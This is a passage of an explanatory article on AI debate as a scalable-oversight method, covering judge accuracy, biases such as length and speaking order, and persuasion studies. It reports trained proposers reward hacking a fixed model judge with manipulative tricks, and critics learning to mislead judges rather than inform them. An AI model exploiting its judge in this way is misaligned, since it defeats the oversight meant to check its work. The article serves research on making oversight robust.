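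Still, the debaters learned something useful. By the end of training, their speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words. The trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also had a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, evaluate every version. The debaters' win rates with this judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with the original judge, but for the consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had learned habits that worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

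Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was 75 percent accurate when it read side-by-side speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, close to the 77 percent for debate. It was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could answer the other, as after two-round ones. An opponent may matter more during training, when a debater who makes unsupported claims has to compete with one who uses quotations.

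### Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a longer and more demanding test at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to earn those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, while the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the baseline, the proposer trained alone and the judge read only the proposer's solution. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress, but not to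 reward either player.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions rose and then fell. In the formula above, s was falling, so the judge must have been approving more solutions of a given quality. Its verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The proposer had learned to address the judge in manipulative ways unrelated to the mathematics, a kind of general trick that best-of-N cannot discover. One such trick appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them when it was 60 percent complete.

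With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peaks on new problems were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy of the proposer's solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The difference of 2.1 percentage points is less certain than it appears in the analysis, which treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers care more that accuracy lasted as training continued. This matters when there is no answer key, because nobody can then tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

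Slower learning may also partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for more training steps. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the size of each learning step to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

Debate also worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In pilot runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The researchers report in an account published alongside *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy also collapsed. If the critic always wins, c and i are both zero, so correct and wrong solutions get the same reward and the proposer has no signal to learn from. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

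Even the restricted critic learned to win rather than inform. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, although its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The rewards also overrode the prompt of a proposer told to give wrong answers, which eventually learned to solve the problems about as well as a proposer without that prompt.

When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. Separate training showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones more easily than it could learn to convince this judge.

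Having the judge choose between two attempts at the same problem, with no critic, did not help either, and reward hacking began sooner than in the baseline. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer brought no benefit. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough, but that finding came from best-of-N selection, where the proposer cannot adapt to its critic. Over long training, a proposer can learn to get past any critic that stays the same.

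### Better solutions from a less reliable judge

In 2026, another team trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics and got a different result. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, and it rose more than in a version without a critic. But in the version with a second exchange, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The published results came from a single run of each version.

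It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. An invented example shows how. Suppose 80 percent of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 30 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

The judge is wrong more than half the time, but the proposer still learns to give correct solutions because they are three times as likely to be rewarded as incorrect ones.

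By the same figures, a win by the proposer can be a much more reliable sign of being right than a win by the critic. The solution is correct in 92 percent of the debates the proposer wins, but it is wrong in only 24 percent of the debates the critic wins. The critic would win 74 percent of debates, and most of those wins would be mistakes by the judge.

In both 2026 training experiments, then, a critic with enough freedom learned to mislead the judge, although the main results differed. The Google DeepMind researchers attribute part of that difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, so the other team had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. The word limit on critiques and the stronger judge may also have contributed to the difference. When the other team used a stronger judge, that judge also began to reject correct solutions, but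 more gradually.

Whether the critic's behaviour is a failure depends on the purpose of the debate. Google DeepMind's researchers intend to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest, so they can tolerate a lying critic if it makes the proposer more careful. The same critic is a serious problem for someone who reads the debate to decide whether an answer is true. Carro and colleagues call it an open challenge to prevent debaters from exploiting judges.

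In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in a form of debate with theoretical guarantees. Training failed even though they had matched the rewards to the theory. A guarantee about optimal players need not hold for models that are still learning in small steps.

### Reading a win rate together with the pressure behind it

Without an answer key, we use a judge's past record to decide how much to trust its verdict. That record comes from debates between particular models. Training those models against the judge changes them, so the record may no longer apply. In the first table, when X won a debate before training, its answer had a 60 percent chance of being true. After training, that chance could be anywhere from 54 to 65 percent, and X's higher rating would not show where in that range.

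Anyone who reports a win rate should therefore say whether the debaters were selected or trained to win and, if so, with which judge, for how long, and with or without an opponent. A 67 percent win rate from a model that has never trained on debates is different evidence from the same rate after the judge that decides the wins has rewarded the model thousands of times. A lack of debate training is only partly reassuring, since most chat models have already learned from human approval.

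Testing trained debaters with a new judge can reveal habits that work only on the judge used in training, as it did with Arnesen and colleagues' consultants, but not weaknesses that both judges share. Two models from the same developer may share many such weaknesses.

The win rate between current versions of a proposer and critic is also hard to interpret, because it can stay level while both improve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore matched each version against slightly earlier and later opponents. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer at about 40 percent, when its accuracy also levelled off. These matches show when the players stop getting better at winning, but the researchers still needed problems with known answers to tell whether the players were getting better at the task. They had to test accuracy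 on these problems repeatedly, because in the baseline the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

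## How much of the result comes from the judge?

The same debate can have a different winner depending on who judges it. A judge may already know the answer, or hold a belief strong enough to decide the verdict. Some judges can check a claim that others have to take on trust. Judges may also favor long arguments or whoever speaks first, regardless of which side is right.

### What the judge knows or believes beforehand

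In the earlier example, X beat Y in 90 percent of debates when X argued the correct side and 50 percent when X argued the incorrect side. Suppose the judge now decides half of the debates from its own beliefs, ignoring the arguments, and the other half as before.

| The judge's beliefs | c | i | X's win rate | X's Elo lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play no part | 90% | 50% | 70% | 147 | 70% |
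| Are always right | 95% | 25% | 60% | 70 | 85% |
| Are right half the time | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70 | 60% |
| Are always wrong | 45% | 75% | 60% | 70 | 35% |

X's win rate falls to 60 percent whether the judge's beliefs are right or wrong. X and Y defend each answer equally often, so the beliefs help both equally and pull the win rate towards 50 percent. Judge accuracy ranges from 35 to 85 percent, even though each debater argues equally well in every row. High accuracy from a knowledgeable judge is therefore little evidence about the debaters.

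A judge who can check claims, for example by testing a quotation or running a program, will reward the debater with better evidence. This should raise c, lower i and widen the gap between careful and careless debaters. But some judges only summarise a critic's claims, as Elasky and colleagues found with gpt-oss on code.

### Comparing accuracy before and after the debate

If researchers ask the same judge for an answer before and after a debate, they can split the change in accuracy into two parts:

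accuracy after = accuracy before + share of judges who correct a wrong answer − share who abandon a correct one

A judge that is right 85 percent of the time after the debates may have been right just as often before them, either because the debates changed none of its answers or because it corrected some and switched just as many from right to wrong.

Even an improvement over the unaided judge can be misleading. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could consult a model did better than either people or the model alone. On exam questions from MMLU, these people were right most often when they had not talked to the model, and their odds of being right fell by about 7 percent with each message they sent. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest,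 though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

An invented case shows how well this strategy can do. A person knows the answers to half of the questions and would guess the others, so is right 75 percent of the time alone. The model is also right 75 percent of the time, on the questions the person knows as well as on the others. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, their accuracy is:

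0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

They beat both baselines without evaluating any arguments. Recchia and colleagues did not find the same pattern on *QuALITY* questions, whose answers people could not have known.

Another useful baseline is the model's own accuracy when it answers the question directly. In a test with 192 people, those who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also read one-round debates were right 73 percent. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 percent, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

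### People gained from debate, but most model judges did not

Carro and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. They analysed 507 judgements by humans and more than 75,000 by models. For each of ten scientific topics, they wrote one true and one false general statement, plus ten pairs of specific statements. For example, one false general statement is that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and a specific dispute on that topic is whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research.

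Participants first said which general statement they believed. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half started from a false belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read three rounds of debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Corrected a wrong answer | Abandoned a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
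| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did, but people abandoned correct answers five times as often with consultancy. Their average confidence also rose more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

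The result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6 percent is not far above chance. The debate group also happened to start 10 percentage points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Most of the gain came from people who began with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, which is still less than half.

The model judges gained, stayed level or lost:

| Model judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
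|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (p < 0.01) |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. GPT-4o started at 86 percent accuracy and gained nothing from the debates, so looking only at its accuracy afterwards would wrongly suggest that it benefited far more than people did. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which would have left the debates little to add. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent.

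To study judges with false beliefs, the researchers told models to believe either the true or the false general statement. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with a false one, changes that nearly cancelled out in the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly corrected itself, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent. These figures may partly measure obedience, because the researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective, though also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

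### Debates about COVID-19

Beliefs about supersonic aircraft are probably easy to give up. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, on which people hold stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

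| Human judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

As in the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate, but consultancy overall did not. The gain from debate was smaller than in that study, but these judges were more accurate to begin with. Sceptics improved with both protocols, with no significant difference between the two. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up about half the time.

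Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, though not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25, so judges in consultancy would have scored better by doing that.

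The two studies' results differ more for model judges. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges personas that imitated the human participants. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after debate, compared with 69.8 percent for similar judges without personas. The five proprietary models that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a belief ended between 51 and 61 percent. A persona may leave more of a model's knowledge intact than an instruction to believe something false. Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on climate claims to see whether the findings held beyond COVID-19, but their human judges saw only COVID-19 claims.

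### How a preference for length lifts a rating

A judge's prior beliefs help whichever debater defends the favoured answer, but a preference for a style helps the same debater on either side. Suppose debater W writes twice as much as debater Y but argues no better. One judge doesn't care about length. Another prefers longer arguments, and whichever side W defends, this preference turns a loss for W into a win in 20 of every 100 debates.

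| Judge | c | i | W's win rate | W's Elo lead | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to length | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 20 points | 60% |
| Prefers length | 80% | 60% | 70% | 147 | 20 points | 60% |

W gains 147 Elo points, but its answers are no more likely to be true. When W wins with the second judge, its answer is 57 percent likely to be true. When Y wins, its answer is 67 percent likely to be true, because Y had to overcome the judge's preference for W.

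Accuracy can also fall. If the judge picks the longer argument in 30 of every 100 debates and decides the rest on merit, c is 72 percent and i is 58 percent, so the truth advantage shrinks to 14 percentage points and accuracy falls to 57 percent.

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) argues that debate is a fair test no matter how weak the judge is, because the game is symmetric. In W's example, the rules treat both debaters alike, and swapping the answers cancels any advantage from having the easier side. But W is still the more long-winded debater after the swap, so W keeps any advantage that comes from length.

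Judges often prefer longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that model judges could prefer an answer padded with repetition. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, model judges preferred longer replies by 17.3 percent and people by 12.9 percent. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer reply can contain more useful information.

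The same problem arises in debates. In their early experiments, Khan and colleagues could not tell whether a change had improved the arguments or only made them longer. Liu and colleagues rewrote detective-story debates, and the wordier versions moved human verdicts by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, although this could be chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). Those versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so length was not the only difference.

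Long arguments can cause errors even when the judge doesn't favour them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models given only basic instructions were worse at ranking long arguments than short ones. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A word limit, which many debate experiments impose, helps with both these errors and a judge's preference for long arguments.

### Speaking order and the judge's own family

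Judges' preference for one speaking position can affect the result more than which side is true. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63 percent of the time with the true answer and 59 percent with the false one. But the study used only four mystery stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from how hard each mystery was.

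Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing model judges every debate in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83 percent of the time when the correct argument came first and 42 percent when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68 and 27 percent. Both chose the first argument about 70 percent of the time, which accounts for much of their poor accuracy after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no order effect.

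Other judges favour whichever side speaks last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found this bias in GPT-3.5, whose verdicts also changed with the labels for the two sides. The usual precaution is to show the judge each debate in both orders. This keeps the bias from helping either debater, but it cannot recover the information lost when a judge decides by position, so win rates still move towards 50 percent and accuracy still falls.

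A judge may also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the difficulty of separating this bias from a correct judgement that those models are better. One solution is to compare the judge with other judges of the same answers, as *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did for three families. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge raised its own family's win rate by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8. In an otherwise even match, an increase of 3.8 percentage points would add about 26 Elo points.

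Hiding the models' names may not stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all its judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8 percent of this bias. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged anonymous selections from a shared list, which had no writing style to recognise. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. These results suggest that judges respond to both style and labels, and that hiding names removes only the labels. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so a judge's preference for its own model family cannot favour either one.

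### Do model judges rate speeches as people do?

If a model judge has the same preferences as people, its verdicts can at least predict what would persuade them. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested this with 631 debate speeches on 76 topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech in support of the topic. Some speeches came from expert human debaters and others from older computer systems, including GPT-2. The researchers then had 23 models rate the same speeches.

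Larger models mostly ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. Generally stronger models were not always better judges, and o3 did relatively poorly. The better judges also gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen 72B gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human ratings. An Elo rating depends only on who wins, so a uniformly harsh judge would not affect it, but a judge that exaggerates the gap between good and bad speeches could.

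When Sternlicht and colleagues added speeches by GPT-4.1, all five judge models they selected rated them above the human experts' speeches. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, are from different model families than GPT-4.1, so a preference for their own family's writing cannot explain the whole result. However, no people rated the new speeches. The evidence that these models judge as people do comes from older and mostly weaker speeches, and may not apply to the writing of current models.

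The ratings also have no answer key. They measure whether people consider a speech good, so a model that agrees with them more closely is a better judge of persuasiveness, but not necessarily of truth.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can correct one another's mistakes if they make different ones. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43 percent of the time before the debates and 63 percent afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debates to 65 percent afterwards, the best result for people in the study. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63 to 62 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

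Model panels did not benefit in the same way, and seven judges were no more accurate than three. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) helps explain why. If K judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8 between judges, three judges provide as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones, and seven provide as much as 1.21. In *SLMJury*, where models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent. Agreement among several model judges, including agreement on a ranking of debaters, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

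Discussion could make model panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels where most judges had a true general belief, accuracy fell from 93 to 82 percent.

Carro and colleagues studied three-judge panels of the same model. Among judges who were in the minority after the debate, 25.8 percent of those assigned a true belief abandoned the correct answer during the discussion, while 17.7 percent of those assigned a false belief adopted it, even though the judges with true beliefs had been more confident. Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise that lies are harder to tell than to refute. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly. There was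 clearer evidence of pressure to conform, since minority judges changed their answers three times as often as majority judges when no consensus was required.

Mixed panels did better. Accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent during discussion among seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. Judges in the minority were more likely to switch to a correct answer than away from one. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

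### Errors that more judging cannot average out

Asking more people helps with random mistakes, but not with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Irving, first author on the original debate proposal, considers this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

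His proposed rule lets one debater override some human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute her, and people answer the basic questions that decide the debate. Bob may mark a share ε of all possible questions as unreliable and replace the human answers to them with his own. If Alice's case depends on one doubtful human judgement, Bob can mark that question and win. With ideal players, she wins only if her case would survive any set of errors of that size. Since Bob cannot list every question, a frozen copy of him would indicate whether he marks a given one, and random checks would ensure that he does not mark too many.

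The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate to those questions, and the judge would be wrong every time. Measuring errors on the questions that debaters reach avoids this problem, but it requires a new assumption about how reliable people are on those questions.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested checking some answers with larger teams and more time, or raising ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it slightly. He admitted the second option "isn't amazing". The commenter also worried that Bob could reject every answer relevant to a particular question, since these would be a tiny share of the answers to all possible questions. The proposal is theoretical, and it would make some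 true statements impossible to defend.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, also from 2025, lists simpler remedies to test, including weighting judgements by confidence, pooling several people's answers, letting judges discuss them, allowing more time, and letting judges question the model. Carro and colleagues' results support confidence weighting and pooling for human judges, but not discussion. Weighting by confidence is riskier with model judges. Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident as a judge, and in Carro and colleagues' panels, a model's confidence depended more on whether its answer matched its assigned belief than on whether the answer was correct.

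Another possible remedy is to direct judges' attention to the evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. People who identified which side used the manipulative style were less likely to choose that side, but only 30 percent identified it. These are correlations, and more careful readers may have done better anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide.

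## What do persuasion tests built on debates measure?

In most of the experiments so far, a judge picked the answer that seemed true, and the researchers checked it against an answer key. Persuasion tests often use political questions, which have no answer key. These tests instead measure one of three outcomes: how far a listener's own opinion moves, which side an audience thinks argued better, or whose arguments remain unrefuted under a set of formal rules. Researchers call all three persuasiveness, but the same debate can have a different result on each.

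### One debate with three results

Suppose X and Y debate whether a town should make its buses free. X claims that free buses would reduce traffic. Y replies that traffic did not fall in a nearby town that tried this, and X points out that the nearby town cut its bus service the same year. Y drops the subject and argues that the town cannot afford to lose the fares. X never answers that, and neither debater gives up its position.

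Suppose X argues for free buses and Y argues against them. Ten listeners rate their support for free buses from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. Their average rises from 30 to 38, so X wins on opinion change. But seven of the ten say Y argued better. Neither debater gives up, so the debate is a draw under formal rules that award a win only when the opponent does.

The listeners' answers are consistent. Most of them started out against free buses, so they had more room to move towards X than towards Y. They may have found Y clearer, or they may still have agreed with Y at the end. The formal rules don't take the listeners' opinions into account.

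The result also depends on whose opinion the researchers measure, because a debater could win over the audience without changing the opponent's mind. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* separates these two roles by adding a neutral third party to models in which two parties try to persuade each other.

### Changing an opponent's mind

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured how the debaters' own opinions changed. Each of their 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Both debaters wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which took about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the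 participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew their side and again after the debate. For those who had argued in favour, the researchers subtracted the rating from 6, so that a higher number always meant closer agreement with the opponent. For example, someone who argued for uniforms and went from 4 to 3 moved from 2 to 3 on the converted scale.

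People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81 percent higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without that information (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out ties (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). The 64.4 percent figure compares people who faced GPT-4 with people who faced a human. It is not a win rate, because nobody judged GPT-4 against its opponent.

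Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage over people was small enough to be due to chance. The original article reported that the information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the p-value to 0.07 after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people, but not that the information was the reason.

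Other evidence on personal information is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive, though they expected other methods might work. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting and cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation did not help.

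In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue for. Putting a case into words may have strengthened their belief in it. A debater's change of opinion therefore reflects both the opponent's persuasiveness and the effect of the debater's own arguing, which a spectator would not experience.

### Champion debaters and models with the same listeners

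Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) avoided this complication in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by giving only one side a position to argue. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

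The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they were more persuasive. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change compared with the control group (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
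|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the models that had outperformed them and see what a model would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

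Each persuader, human or model, talked to listeners without an opponent, and the researchers compared the average changes in opinion. Models changed listeners' opinions more on average than champion debaters did, but the study did not test whether a model would beat a champion in a debate before a judge.

Much of the models' lead seems to come from the amount they wrote. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited models to about the debaters' length and speed, the lead over coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

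The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims models made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in opinion change. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

The experiment is strong evidence that length and speed together matter, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. Coached debaters made 54 percent more claims but gained only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. That result doesn't rule out the claims as the explanation. If opinion change grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, the drop from 37 claims to 12 implies that 54 percent more claims would add about 1.6 points,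 which is within the margin of error.

An advantage that comes from writing more would not carry over to most of the debates described earlier, which give both sides the same word limit. A model that persuades people by writing five times as much as a human does could be an ordinary debater under that limit.

The advantage also doesn't depend on accuracy. The total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

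The size of the change also depends on when and how researchers measure it. Five to ten months later, among listeners who answered again, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

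### Verdicts on who argued better

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written which side, then picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

The model won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. With only 100 debates, its win rate is indistinguishable from 50 percent. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most aspects of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

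Judges can reward presentation, as the earlier results on their biases suggest. But the model's better presentation did not give it a clear lead in wins here. Either the raters gave presentation little weight, or the model had weaknesses that offset this advantage.

The raters also reported their views before and after each debate. These views tended to shift towards the side they picked as the winner, whether that side was the model's or the human's. It is unclear whether raters changed their views because one debater argued better, or judged that debater better because they had come to agree with its conclusion.

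Win rates also compare debaters only with their opponents, while opinion change has a natural zero, which is no change. A rater has to pick a winner even if neither side was persuasive, so two dull debaters get the same win rates as two brilliant ones if each pair is evenly matched. Opinion change may not distinguish these debates either, because two strong arguments can cancel out and leave it at zero.

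### Winning when the opponent gives up

In the formal study of argumentation, researchers treat a debate as a game with rules. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives an example in which Paul claims his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but cites newspaper reports of airbags that inflate without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then mentions the car's high top speed, and Paul withdraws his claim, so Olga wins.

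The rules track each speaker's commitments, which are the statements the speaker has publicly made or accepted and not withdrawn. Speakers need not believe their commitments. As Prakken notes, a defendant may maintain his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debate platform called PERSUASIO for *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's original claim or retracts its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw and counts as half a win for each side.

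The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of three older models. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated as a single model, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up earlier arguments. The students and models held 192 debates about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people.

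Robinson and colleagues also asked a crowd which debaters were more persuasive. The crowd made 9,702 comparisons, each between two four-turn excerpts from different debates in which the debaters being compared had argued from the same political side. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to these comparisons and another to the formal results.

Models took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. The crowd's favourite, the GPT-4o team that could look up arguments, came 13th in the formal ranking. A student who was 15th with the crowd came first in the formal ranking, and students held five of its top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). The extra agents and the lookup generally helped with the crowd but often hurt in the formal ranking.

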